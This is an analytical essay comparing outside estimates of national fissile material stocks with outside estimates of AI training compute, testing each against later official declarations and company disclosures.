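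Reading a million tokens takes about 2 × 10⁶ × N operations, where N is the number of active parameters. OpenAI initially charged $1.25 for this. If it used H100s at $2 an hour and half their 16-bit peak speed, $1.25 would pay for about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations, enough for a model with 560 billion active parameters. Newer GB200 chips at $3.20 an hour, running at 60% of their 8-bit peak speed, would raise the parameter estimate to about 2.1 trillion. These are upper limits if OpenAI doesn't sell below cost, and the actual number would be much lower if it makes a large profit on each token.

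Output speed also limits how many active parameters a model can have, because chips have to read them from memory for each new token. Eight H100s can read about 27 trillion bytes per second. If they write 100 tokens a second for a user, they can read at most 270 billion bytes for each token, or 270 billion parameters at 8 bits each. But an outsider doesn't know how many chips share the work. Developers can also have a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check at once, which speeds up output and makes the large model seem smaller than it is.

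The parameter-count formula also requires the number of training tokens, which the analyst cannot infer from price or speed. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 80 trillion tokens would take 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the usual estimate for GPT-5. One with 250 billion parameters and 100 trillion tokens would take 1.5 × 10²⁶. If the parameters are uncertain by a factor of 2.5, the tokens by a factor of 3 and the addition for reinforcement learning by a factor of 1.5, and these errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 4.4. GPT-5's training compute could then be anywhere from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

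OpenAI's chip count does little to narrow that range. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. At 40% utilization over 90 days, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take only about 16,000 H100s, and even 2.2 × 10²⁶ would take about 72,000.

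OpenAI's other work is a reason to expect a figure toward the lower end. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* argues that OpenAI would have needed more time to scale up the later stages of training enough to exceed GPT-4.5's total, and that it probably chose not to wait because of competition. Because this argument is about the company's incentives, it supports a ranking of the two models more easily than a specific FLOP count.

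### Why scores are less reliable than isotopes

The graphite and benchmark methods both use a curve to convert a measurement into past production. The graphite curve follows from nuclear physics, and boron-10 absorbs neutrons equally readily wherever the reactor is. Gesh calls the graphite method "resistant to tampering" because only neutron irradiation can change the isotope ratios in the way the method measures. An operator could remove the graphite or refuse access, but faking the exposure would be very hard.

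The relationship between training compute and benchmark scores changes as training methods improve. If developers learn to reach the same score with a third of the compute, a curve fitted to older models will give an estimate three times too high. For example, GPT-5 outperforms GPT-4.5 on many benchmarks but probably took less compute to train, so an analyst who used one curve for both would rank their compute in the wrong order. Using more benchmarks doesn't solve this, because an improvement in training can raise all the scores together.

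Models that learn from other models' outputs cause a similar error. DeepSeek, for example, trained several small models on text written by its reasoning model R1. Such a model can score well after relatively little training, because much of the computation behind its abilities went into training the larger model. The benchmark method would then overestimate the small model's training compute. An analyst who wanted to include the computation behind the larger model couldn't tell from test scores alone that the developer had used it.

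Developers can also train a model specifically for popular benchmarks, or keep their best model private and release a weaker one. If researchers use benchmark-based compute estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, their reasoning becomes partly circular, because the estimates already assume a relationship between the two. Epoch AI therefore recommends leaving those estimates out of such studies.

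### Signed logs and proof-of-training

Developers could create better evidence by recording a training run as it happens. In one kind of proposal, proof-of-training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model's parameters, along with the data and settings used since the previous copy. The developer also gives an inspector a short digital fingerprint of each record when it is made, so that the inspector can detect later changes. The inspector can then choose a few intervals at random, repeat the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and check whether it leads to the next copy.

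This can take much less compute than repeating the whole run. If a tenth of the intervals are false and the inspector checks 30 at random, the chance of finding at least one false interval is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. In a log with 3,000 equal intervals, the 30 checks would take 1% of the original compute. The inspector would have to allow for small differences in the results, because large groups of chips don't always add numbers in the same order.

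A successful proof-of-training check shows that the recorded training could have produced the model, but not that the record is complete. The developer could leave out a separate run, or the computation used to generate training text with another model. Graphite gives a more complete record because neutrons from undeclared operation change its isotopes in the same way as neutrons from declared operation. A digital signature can show who made a log and that nobody has changed it since, but the log may have been false from the start.

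A counter inside each chip that recorded its total operations and that the owner couldn't reset would be closer to a physical trace. An inspector could compare the total with the developer's training logs to look for work missing from the logs. But the counter's reliability would depend on how well the manufacturer had protected it, and the inspector would need to find all the chips. The total would also include operations used to answer users' questions and run experiments, so the developer would still have to account for those.

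Electricity records exist for many data centers and are partly outside the developer's control. At 1,450 watts per H100 and 40% utilization, a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would use about 51 gigawatt-hours. The records can put an upper limit on how much computation a site performed, but they don't distinguish training from other work. New counters and proof-of-training would come too late for models whose developers kept no verifiable logs, whereas scientists can still take useful samples from reactor graphite installed in the 1940s.

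## How nuclear estimates compared with later official figures

Outsiders can check an estimate of fissile material only if the state later publishes a better figure, and few states have. The United States and the United Kingdom have declared their military stocks of both plutonium and HEU. North Korea reportedly gave the United States a plutonium figure in 2008, and Russian officials have made a few remarks that imply rough totals. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (2010) had to make its own estimates of the stocks held by China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. For most of these states, analysts can still only compare earlier estimates with later ones, which can show that at least one is wrong but not which one.

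### American plutonium

In *The U.S. Nuclear Stockpile* (1982), Arkin, Cochran and Hoenig estimated the American weapon stockpile from open sources. In 1986, Frank von Hippel, David Albright and Barbara Levi published a study of the fissile material in American and Soviet weapons. Cochran and three colleagues published a book on American warhead production in 1987.

These analysts had much better information than those who later studied Khushab. In the 1970s and early 1980s, the US government published the separative work its enrichment plants did each year and the share of uranium-235 left in their waste. In the mid-1980s it published the heat output of its production reactors. The analysts therefore had official figures for most of the terms in the production formula and mainly had to work out how much material each unit of heat or separative work yielded.

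The Department of Energy's 1996 history of plutonium production put the output of the 14 production reactors at 103.4 tonnes, according to Cochran's *U.S. Inventories of Nuclear Weapons and Weapon-Usable Fissile Material* (1996). In the 2011 consistency test, von Hippel divided the declared output by the heat data from the 1980s and got 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day for Hanford. Alexander Glaser had calculated 0.87 grams from the physics of the reactors, so an analyst who used that yield would have underestimated output by about 3%.

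Tritium production at Savannah River had lowered the plutonium output, so von Hippel used the missing plutonium to estimate how much tritium the reactors had made. He estimated about 7.5 kilograms a year from 1970 to 1984, enough to offset the decay of a 130-kilogram stock. That stock works out to about 6 grams for each of the 23,000 American warheads of the early 1980s. Modern warheads use a few grams, so tritium is a believable explanation for the gap.

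### American highly enriched uranium

The department finished a similar history of HEU in January 2001 but didn't release it until 2006. *A Review of the U.S. Highly Enriched Uranium Declaration* (Aftergood, 2007) describes a five-year campaign to obtain the history under the Freedom of Information Act.

An earlier outside estimate was close to the official figure, about 6% lower when both are measured by their uranium-235 content. *Managing Military Uranium and Plutonium in the United States* (Bunn and Holdren, 1997) reported a figure of 645 tonnes for the end of 1994, expressed as uranium enriched to 90%, and an uncertainty of 25 to 30% for estimates of this kind. That amount would have contained about 580 tonnes of uranium-235. The official stock in September 1996 was 741 tonnes, which contained 620 tonnes of uranium-235, an average of 84%, according to *Global stocks and production of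 fissile materials, 2010* (Glaser and Mian). Comparing the total weights instead gives a gap of 13%, about half of which comes from the difference in enrichment.

Bunn and Holdren had warned of this problem. Outsiders calculated the amount of HEU from separative work without knowing how highly the plants had enriched it. If much of it was enriched to less than 90%, the total tonnage would be higher than the outsiders estimated, but the amount of uranium-235 would be about the same.

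Cochran's 1996 report divided the stock by use. It kept the 1987 book's estimate of about 500 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium in weapons or assigned to them, which Cochran believed was accurate to within 10 tonnes. It added a guess of 229 tonnes of less-enriched HEU, with 23 tonnes at 70% and 206 tonnes at 37.5%, the same proportions as in a batch the government had recently removed from the weapon stock. Cochran checked the sum of about 730 tonnes against an official announcement that the country had produced 994 tonnes of HEU. Subtracting that sum and another 50 tonnes in storage left about 220 tonnes for reactor fuel, which seemed reasonable.

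However, the 994 tonnes evidently included HEU that the plants later fed back in and enriched further. The history released in 2006 gave net production of about 850 tonnes, including 164 tonnes for naval reactors. That leaves at most 686 tonnes for weapons and all other uses, so Cochran's 730 tonnes was too high.

Cochran's guess about less-enriched HEU, which amounts to about 93 tonnes of uranium-235, is the likely cause of the discrepancy. According to von Hippel's analysis of the declaration, the plants produced about 102 tonnes of uranium-235 in HEU enriched below 90% but fed 60 of them back in, leaving 42. Cochran's guess was close to gross production but more than twice the net amount. An official total had seemed to confirm the guess because Cochran didn't know what the total included.

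The estimate of 500 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium seems more accurate. The declared net production contained 750 tonnes of uranium-235, of which about 42 tonnes was in less-enriched HEU and 160 in naval fuel. IPFM's 2010 report lists another 57 tonnes consumed in production reactors and other non-naval reactors, 35 exported and about 12 lost in weapon tests and waste. Subtracting these leaves about 444 tonnes of uranium-235, equivalent to 475 tonnes of uranium enriched to 93.5%. This is too rough to test Cochran's claimed margin of 10 tonnes either way, but it suggests that the 1987 figure was accurate to within about 5%.

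Later stocks were easier to estimate from an official starting point. Glaser and Mian's figures for 2010 add up to 614 tonnes, including material waiting to be diluted into reactor fuel. If dilution had continued at its average rate since 2004, about 570 tonnes would have remained in September 2013. Aftergood (2016) reports in *U.S. Declassifies Highly Enriched Uranium Inventory* that the official figure for that date was 585.6 tonnes, so the projection would have been less than 3% too low.

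### The uranium-235 balance

Von Hippel also checked whether the United States had bought enough uranium to produce what it declared. The government purchased about 250,000 tonnes of natural uranium, containing about 1,800 tonnes of uranium-235. Von Hippel subtracted what was left in natural and low-enriched uranium at the end of the Cold War and compared the remainder with the amount that declared production would have needed:

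| Item | Uranium-235 (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Purchased in natural uranium | 1,800 |
| Left in fuel stocks for the production reactors | −55 |
| Left at the enrichment plants | −250 |
| Net amount used | 1,495 |
| In the HEU produced | 750 |
| Consumed in natural and slightly enriched reactor fuel | 100 |
| In waste from making HEU | 550 |
| In waste from enriching reactor fuel | 69 |
| Total required | 1,469 |

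The two totals differ by 26 tonnes, or less than 2%. Von Hippel considered this agreement better than expected, given the uncertainties. Rounding alone could account for most of the difference. The 1,800-tonne figure is based on natural uranium containing 0.72% uranium-235. At the more precise 0.711%, the purchases contained 1,778 tonnes, and the difference is 4 tonnes.

Even a discrepancy of 26 tonnes would matter for disarmament. If the government had used that material to make undeclared HEU and left the usual share in the waste, the HEU would have contained about 15 tonnes of uranium-235. That is enough for about 800 warheads, each using 20 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium. The balance is good evidence that the declaration is broadly right, but it can't rule out a hidden stock of that size.

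Von Hippel also calculated how much separative work the declared HEU would have required each year. The result matched the published figures reasonably well until about 1964, when the plants began to produce large amounts of fuel for power reactors. The calculation depends on how much uranium-235 the plants left in their waste. A kilogram of 90% enriched uranium takes about 193 separative work units if the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, but 227 if it contains 0.2%. Von Hippel didn't have to assume a value because the United States had also published the waste figures.

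The American case is therefore strong evidence that the formulas work, but only weak evidence that outsiders can estimate the inputs. Pakistan has not published the heat output of its reactors, and the largest errors about Khushab and France's enrichment plant probably came from the assumed power or capacity. The test also compares one set of US government figures with another, and a government could falsify both, though it would have had to plan consistent figures for purchases, enrichment, reactor heat and production over several decades.

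### British imports and exports

The United Kingdom announced in 1998 that it had 21.9 tonnes of military HEU. A report in 2006 gave almost the same amount, 21.86 tonnes, for March 2002. Bunn and Holdren estimated a total of just under 53 tonnes for all the nuclear-armed states other than the United States and Russia, with no separate figure for Britain. The British declaration and IPFM's 2010 estimates of 26 tonnes for France and 16 for China add up to about 64 tonnes, so Bunn and Holdren's earlier total was probably at least 11 tonnes too low.

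The British figure probably accounted for most of the shortfall. IPFM's estimate for China was lower than most earlier ones, so the Chinese figure is unlikely to be the reason. If the earlier total included about as much for France as IPFM did, it left no more than about 11 tonnes for Britain, half the declared amount.

Imports may explain an error of that size. IPFM estimates that Britain's own enrichment plant at Capenhurst made 9 to 13 tonnes of HEU between 1955 and 1962, while the United States supplied at least 14 tonnes. The two governments had disclosed only the 7.5 tonnes transferred between 1960 and 1979. An analyst who correctly estimated British production but didn't know about the transfers would have found only about half of the stock.

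The trade also reduced Britain's plutonium stock. In 2000 the government reported that it had sent 5.9 tonnes to the United States, 5.4 of them in exchange for HEU and tritium. Britain's declared military stock was 7.6 tonnes, of which it considered 4.4 excess, leaving 3.2 for weapons. Because of the trade, an estimate of the plutonium stock based only on British reactor output would have been far too high, and an estimate of the HEU stock based only on Capenhurst's output would have been too low.

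Bunn and Holdren's plutonium total for the smaller nuclear states, just under 13 tonnes, is harder to judge because the comparison depends on whether Britain's excess plutonium is counted. Without it, Britain has 3.2 tonnes and Glaser and Mian's figures for the same countries add up to about 12.4 tonnes, so the earlier total was nearly right. With it, Britain has 7.6 tonnes and the figures add up to about 16.8 tonnes, so the earlier total was about a quarter too low.

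### Russia's partial disclosures

In 1993 Russia agreed to sell the United States 500 tonnes of HEU after diluting it into reactor fuel. Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, said that year that the 500 tonnes was "somewhere around 40 percent of all reserves." That implies a stock of about 1,250 tonnes, or 1,110 to 1,430 tonnes if "around 40 percent" means 35 to 45 percent.

Bunn and Holdren reported an outside estimate of 1,050 tonnes for the end of 1994, 16% below the central figure implied by Mikhailov's remark, which gave only a rough percentage. In 2010, IPFM estimated that the Soviet Union had produced 1,250 ± 120 tonnes of 90% enriched uranium, plus 220 tonnes for reactor fuel. After about 90 tonnes of losses and use, some 1,160 tonnes would have remained in 1993. This is between the 1,050-tonne estimate and the figure implied by Mikhailov's remark.

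IPFM's 2009 report put the world's HEU at 1,600 tonnes, plus or minus 300, and attributed the wide range to Russia's failure to declare its production. A year later the panel estimated 1,475 tonnes, plus or minus 125. The uncertainty for Russia has not narrowed since. Glaser and Mian listed 670 tonnes for Russia, plus or minus 120, excluding material still to be diluted, and the 2026 tables that accompany Kristensen and Korda's chapter give 672 with the same range. At 20 kilograms per warhead, 120 tonnes is enough for 6,000 warheads.

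The independent plutonium estimate that Bunn and Holdren cite comes to about 130 tonnes of military material at the end of 1994, after about 30 tonnes of civilian plutonium is subtracted. A US government source put the military stock at about 170 tonnes. IPFM's later reconstruction gives 130 tonnes, plus or minus 8, produced for weapons by 1994. About 17 tonnes of that had gone into weapon tests or waste or been lost with three sunken submarines, leaving a military stock of about 113 tonnes. If that is right, the independent estimate was about 15% too high and the government one about 50% too high.

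IPFM could narrow its range because Russian memoirs and historical documents had revealed how far operators raised reactor power. The first reactor, Reactor A at Mayak in the Urals, was designed for 100 megawatts. Igor Kurchatov, the program's scientific leader, soon proposed running it at 170 to 190 megawatts in winter and 140 to 150 in summer, when the cooling water was warmer. After further upgrades it reached 650 megawatts in the 1950s and averaged 900 from 1965 until it closed in 1987. Three other reactors at Mayak went from 300 to 1,200 megawatts. An outsider who knew only the original designs of these reactors would have underestimated their later power by a factor of four to nine.

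The documents also report that Reactor A made only 16.5 kilograms of plutonium in 1948 and 19 in 1949, because its aluminum tubes corroded and leaked water into the graphite. Replacing the tubes took about three months.

The reported power and output for later years are consistent. Each of the three upgraded reactors had a full power of 1,200 megawatts and made about 270 kilograms of plutonium a year. At 0.9 grams per megawatt-day, they would have run at an average of 68% of full power, which is plausible. But Russia has published no comprehensive account, so nobody outside its government can check whether the true total lies within IPFM's range.

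### North Korea's reported declaration

North Korea gave the United States a plutonium declaration in June 2008. The 2026 tables list it as a reported stock of 37 kilograms, whereas Glaser and Mian, using the same *Washington Post* article, listed it as reported production of 31 kilograms. The two figures may refer to different things, such as all the plutonium in the reactor fuel and the part North Korea had separated, but neither set of tables explains the difference.

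IPFM estimated a stock of 34 kilograms in 2010. By then North Korea had tested two weapons and, by Glaser and Mian's figures, had separated another 8 to 10 kilograms. The two tests must therefore have used a total of 5 to 7 kilograms if the declaration was for 31 kilograms, or 11 to 13 if it was for 37. Either is possible, since a bomb can use as much plutonium as the Nagasaki weapon's 6 kilograms or considerably less, so the 2010 estimate doesn't help decide which figure is correct.

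Glaser and Mian's estimate isn't an independent test of the declaration either, because their tables list the declared amount as part of its basis. The 2026 tables give a stock of about 40 kilograms, after three more unloadings of reactor fuel and a total of six nuclear tests.

### China, India and other states without declarations

IPFM's 2010 report lowered the estimate of Chinese plutonium after new evidence emerged about two reactors, at Jiuquan and Guangyuan. China had just released information about an abandoned underground site at Fuling, which it had planned as a backup for Jiuquan. Fuling was to have three reactors of 80 megawatts each, 240 megawatts in total, which suggested that Jiuquan had been designed for about 250 megawatts. Guangyuan appeared to be a copy of Jiuquan, so IPFM assumed it had the same design power, much less than earlier analysts had assumed. The new estimate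 was 2 tonnes produced and 1.8 tonnes remaining after nuclear tests.

IPFM lowered its estimate of China's HEU because it revised the dates when two plants stopped making it. Earlier estimates assumed that the Lanzhou enrichment plant made HEU until 1987, but IPFM concluded that it had switched to low-enriched uranium in 1980. IPFM also concluded that a second plant, at Heping, had stopped making HEU in 1987 instead of 1989. The estimate of India's plutonium fell mainly because its two reactors had probably produced less heat than analysts had assumed.

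The following table compares the figures in the 2011 and 2026 SIPRI Yearbooks for stocks that governments have not declared:

| Military stock | 2010 (tonnes) | Start of 2025 (tonnes) | Range as a share of the central figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, plutonium | 1.8 ± 0.8 | 2.9 ± 0.6 | 44% → 21% |
| China, HEU | 16 ± 4 | 14 ± 3 | 25% → 21% |
| India, plutonium | 0.5 ± 0.14 | 0.73 ± 0.17 | 28% → 23% |
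| Israel, plutonium | 0.8 ± 0.13 | 0.87 ± 0.1 | 16% → 11% |
| Pakistan, plutonium | 0.1 ± 0.02 | 0.62 ± 0.21 | 20% → 34% |
| Pakistan, HEU | 2.6 ± 0.4 | 5.5 ± 1.6 | 15% → 29% |
| France, HEU | 26 ± 6 | 25 ± 6 | 23% → 24% |
| Russia, plutonium | 128 ± 8 | 88 ± 8 | 6% → 9% |
| Russia, HEU | 670 ± 120 | 672 ± 120 | 18% → 18% |

China's plutonium is the clearest example of how a published range can be too narrow. China stopped production in 1991, so the increase in the estimate from 1.8 to 2.9 tonnes can only come from a reassessment. The 2026 tables cite a 2017 study by Hui Zhang for this change. The new central estimate is above the top of the earlier range, so the downward revision of 2010 was probably at least partly mistaken, even though it drew on new evidence. Without a Chinese declaration, the 2017 figure could be wrong too.

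Most of the other large changes have different causes. Russia's plutonium figure fell mainly because the later table leaves out material that Russia had committed not to use in weapons. Pakistan went from one plutonium reactor in the 2010 estimate to four by 2025, and it kept producing HEU. India's increase of 230 kilograms is consistent with 14 or 15 years of output from its Dhruva reactor, which IPFM estimated to produce 11 to 17.8 kilograms a year.

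Estimates of India's plutonium from power reactors are much more uncertain. IPFM estimated in 2010 that India had separated 3.5 ± 0.5 tonnes of it outside international safeguards. The 2026 tables list 11 ± 6 tonnes. India intends this plutonium for reactor fuel.

The ranges partly reflect judgment. Glaser and Mian based their tables on IPFM's 2010 report, which gave China's plutonium as 1.8 tonnes plus or minus 0.5 and Pakistan's HEU as 2.6 tonnes plus or minus 1. The SIPRI table has the same central figures, but IPFM's range is narrower for China and more than twice as wide for Pakistan.

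### Errors in the official figures

Official figures depend on old records and measurements that may also be wrong. Cochran found minor errors and inconsistencies in the 1996 American data, some of which the Department of Energy acknowledged. When the British government compiled its HEU history, many records from the early years had been destroyed. The government could still measure its existing HEU, but it had less evidence of how much it had produced.

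In the American HEU account, about 3 tonnes of uranium-235 remained unexplained in 2004. That is only 0.4% of production but enough for 150 weapons, according to IPFM. The panel thinks that most of the gap comes from waste that operators underestimated, and that someone probably stole hundreds of kilograms from a fuel plant at Apollo, Pennsylvania. Savannah River had about 0.4 tonnes more HEU than the records could explain, so the national total of 3 tonnes is the net of errors in both directions.

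There was a larger discrepancy in the plutonium account. The US government estimated in 1996 that 3.4 tonnes of plutonium had gone into waste. Robert Alvarez, a former Department of Energy official, later used the department's newer waste data to estimate 12.7 tonnes, in a study summarized by the Institute for Policy Studies.

One disposal trench at Hanford shows how the official figure could be so low. Operating records indicated it had received about 27 kilograms of plutonium, but later soil samples suggested as much as 150. Workers removed 58 kilograms from the top 30 centimeters alone. Before 1970, when the United States made most of its plutonium, technicians could measure the material in waste much less accurately than in the main production process.

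Of the additional 9.3 tonnes of plutonium in waste, at least 3.7 tonnes was material that officials had once planned to recover and later reclassified as waste. Another 2.8 tonnes could account for plutonium already missing from the 1996 balance. That leaves up to 2.8 tonnes that the reactors may have made without its appearing in the production records, which is close to the top of Alvarez's range of 0.4 to 3 tonnes.

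In 2012 the US government updated its plutonium balance, putting the stock at 95.4 tonnes in September 2009, compared with 99.5 tonnes in 1994. Adding 3 tonnes to the official total of 111.4 tonnes, which includes plutonium from abroad, would raise it by less than 3%. For the original Hanford reactors, the yield Glaser calculated was also within about 3% of the yield implied by the official declaration. Because the official account may itself be off by about 3%, outsiders can't use it to show that an estimate is more accurate than that.

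## How compute estimates compared with later disclosures

AI developers that disclose a model's training compute usually do so on release, before outsiders have tried to estimate it. DeepSeek, for example, released DeepSeek-V3 with its chip-hours, parameters and tokens. Because DeepSeek published these inputs, the agreement between the hardware method and the operation count shows that the arithmetic works, but it is little evidence of how well outsiders can guess the inputs when a developer keeps them secret.

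An outside estimate is properly tested only if it was made before the more reliable figure was available. The table lists the closest examples, but only the two DeepSeek-R1 cases clearly meet this standard.

| Quantity | Outside estimate | Better figure | Estimate ÷ better figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first stage of reinforcement learning | 500,000 chip-hours | 101,000 chip-hours | 5.0 |
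| DeepSeek-R1, all training after V3 | $1 million | $294,000 | 3.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, training compute | 10²⁶ FLOP | About 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, from a statement about cost | 2.9 |
| OpenAI's chips at the start of 2025 | 500,000 GPUs | 384,000 H100-equivalents, from disclosed power | 1.3 |

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on January 20, 2025. Its paper described the reinforcement learning but not how much computation it took. Epoch AI soon published an estimate for the first stage, calculated by multiplying training steps, questions per step, answers per question, tokens per answer, active parameters, and operations per parameter for each token.

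8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 × (37 × 10⁹) × 8 ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

Epoch AI took the number of steps and the average length of the answers from charts in DeepSeek's paper. The paper didn't give the number of questions or answers, so Epoch AI used values from earlier DeepSeek work and called this its largest source of uncertainty. Assuming the same utilization as in V3's pretraining, the first stage would have taken about 500,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $1 million at $2 per chip-hour. Epoch AI also used $1 million as its estimate for all of R1's training after V3, and thought this was about as likely to be too high as too low.

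DeepSeek published the actual chip-hours that September in *Nature*, in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). CTV News reported that this was the company's first published figure for R1's training cost. The first stage ran on 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. Later training took another 41,000 chip-hours, and preparing example answers took 5,000. At $2 an hour, the total of 147,000 chip-hours comes to $294,000.

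The estimate was therefore too high by a factor of 5 for the first stage and 3.4 for the total. The error in FLOP was much larger. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that each step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, or 512 answers, whereas Epoch AI had assumed 65,536. Training took 10,400 steps instead of the estimated 8,000, so the model generated about 5.3 million answers, roughly a hundredth of the number in the estimate.

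A misreading of DeepSeek's term "batch size" may explain most of the gap between Epoch AI's estimate and the later disclosure. The batch size of 512 reported for R1 counts answers, not questions. If the 1,024 in DeepSeek's earlier work also counted answers, Epoch AI's calculation included an extra factor of 64, the number of answers per question.

Under Epoch AI's other assumptions, 5.3 million answers would have taken about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. The answers probably averaged more than the assumed 4,000 tokens, because DeepSeek doubled the maximum length late in the run and the model then wrote longer answers. Even at 10,000 tokens each, the total would be about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, a fortieth of the estimate.

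The error in chip-hours was smaller because Epoch AI had also greatly overestimated how busy the chips would be. The disclosed hours imply a utilization of roughly 2 to 4% of the H800's 16-bit peak, compared with 35% in V3's pretraining. Epoch AI had considered even a fivefold drop unrealistic. The two errors partly offset each other, so the cost estimate was much more accurate than the FLOP estimate it was based on.

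DeepSeek's account of the procedure helps explain the low utilization. In each round, the model generated 8,192 answers, which the software then used for 16 training steps. The 10,400 steps took 650 rounds, which averaged 18 minutes each. DeepSeek served R1 to customers at 50 tokens a second, and at that speed one answer of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes. Each chip processed only about 16 answers at a time, and fewer as the short ones finished.

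These errors had little effect on the total for the finished model, because V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding Epoch AI's figure for the first stage to that gives a total less than 20% too high. The same errors would matter far more for a model that used half its training compute for reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek's $294,000 figure also excludes the cost of training V3, which was over $5 million at the same hourly price, and the cost of preparatory experiments with a smaller model. DeepSeek reported the figure itself, but its parts are consistent, since 512 chips running for 198 hours gives about 101,000 chip-hours.

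### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In early 2025 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, treated Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a model trained with about 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic then contacted him, and he published a correction, which Willison (2025) reproduced on March 2. According to the correction, Anthropic said the model would not be considered a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train.

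The two parts of this statement are consistent. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million. Epoch AI lists the model at 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a third of Mollick's figure.

This tests Mollick's estimate but not Epoch AI's, because Epoch AI calculated its figure from Anthropic's statement. The statement is also vague, and Epoch AI's range for the model runs from about a ninth of Mollick's estimate to just under it.

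### GPT-4

Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, has become a common reference point for other models, but it depends on leaked information. Transformer reports that leaked data analyzed by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, pointed to around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so at 30 to 50% utilization the run would have used between 1.8 × 10²⁵ and 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

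If the leak is right, Epoch AI's figure is unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of about 1.6. Nearly all the doubt is about whether the leak is accurate. In its methods guide, Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" estimate, a label that allows for an error of a factor of 31. In its list of large models, it labels the same estimate "low-precision".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that "foundational model training" had cost "much more" than $100 million, according to CTV News. The leaked run would have used about 57 million chip-hours, which would cost $114 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. Altman's statement gives the leaked figures only weak support, because his phrase could cover several models or the experiments before the final run.

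The other statement comes from the AI company Inflection, which said its model Inflection-2.5 had used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inflection had reported 10²⁵ FLOP for its previous model, Inflection-2, which performed worse. If Inflection-2.5 used at least as much, GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 20% more than Epoch AI's estimate. But Inflection was also an outsider and may have relied on the same leak.

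Neither statement gives a chip count, a training time or a FLOP total for GPT-4, so the estimate has not been tested as R1's was.

### GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Grok 4

Some estimates can only be compared with other estimates. Epoch AI's list estimates GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on benchmark scores. Epoch AI's separate analysis of OpenAI's spending started instead from the computing cluster, using satellite images and other evidence. It estimated a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and a training run of 90 to 165 days (10th to 90th percentile for both).

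At 40% utilization, the smallest cluster and shortest run give 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the largest cluster and longest run give 5.6 × 10²⁶. The geometric midpoint is about 2.6 × 10²⁶, four times the 6.4 × 10²⁵ estimated from benchmark scores. Even with the smallest cluster and the shortest run, utilization would have to be only 21% for the cluster estimate to match the benchmark one. Epoch AI says it has more evidence about the cluster and the duration than about the FLOP total, so the higher figure seems more likely.

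The usual estimate of GPT-5's training compute, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is about a fifth of the cluster-based figure for GPT-4.5 but nearly equal to the benchmark-based one. Epoch AI's view that GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5 is therefore much more likely to be correct if the cluster-based figure is right.

Public estimates for xAI's largest runs have differed even more. According to Transformer, some observers thought xAI might have reached 10²⁷ FLOP, while others put the figure closer to 10²⁶. Epoch AI's estimates are in between, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3 and about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

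xAI's first 100,000 chips in Memphis became operational in September 2024, which allows a rough check on Grok 3's training compute. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, the chips would have needed about 135 days to perform 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That fits between September and February but leaves little time for anything else. A 90-day run would give 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. It extrapolated this from Grok 3 by assuming how much xAI had scaled up the training, so an error in the Grok 3 figure probably carries over. Performing 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in those hours would require a utilization of 57% of the chips' 16-bit peak, which is above the typical 30 to 50%, or 29% of their 8-bit peak. If xAI trained mainly with 16-bit numbers at 40% utilization, the same hours would give only 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI says that xAI's public statements are often vague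 and that the uncertainty is significant.

Changes in compute estimates are hard to trace. Epoch AI's *Changelog* for its model database records changes to the documentation and presentation, but not to the estimates for individual models. By contrast, anyone can compare the fissile material tables in old and new SIPRI Yearbooks and see that the estimate of China's plutonium stock was revised upward.

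### Benchmark estimates on held-out models

Researchers can test the benchmark method without waiting for a disclosure. They take a model with known training compute, leave it out when fitting the curves, and estimate its compute from its scores. Epoch AI published seven such results. In the last three, it left out all the Llama 3 models at once.

| Model left out | Actual FLOP | Estimated FLOP | Error |
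|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 times too low |
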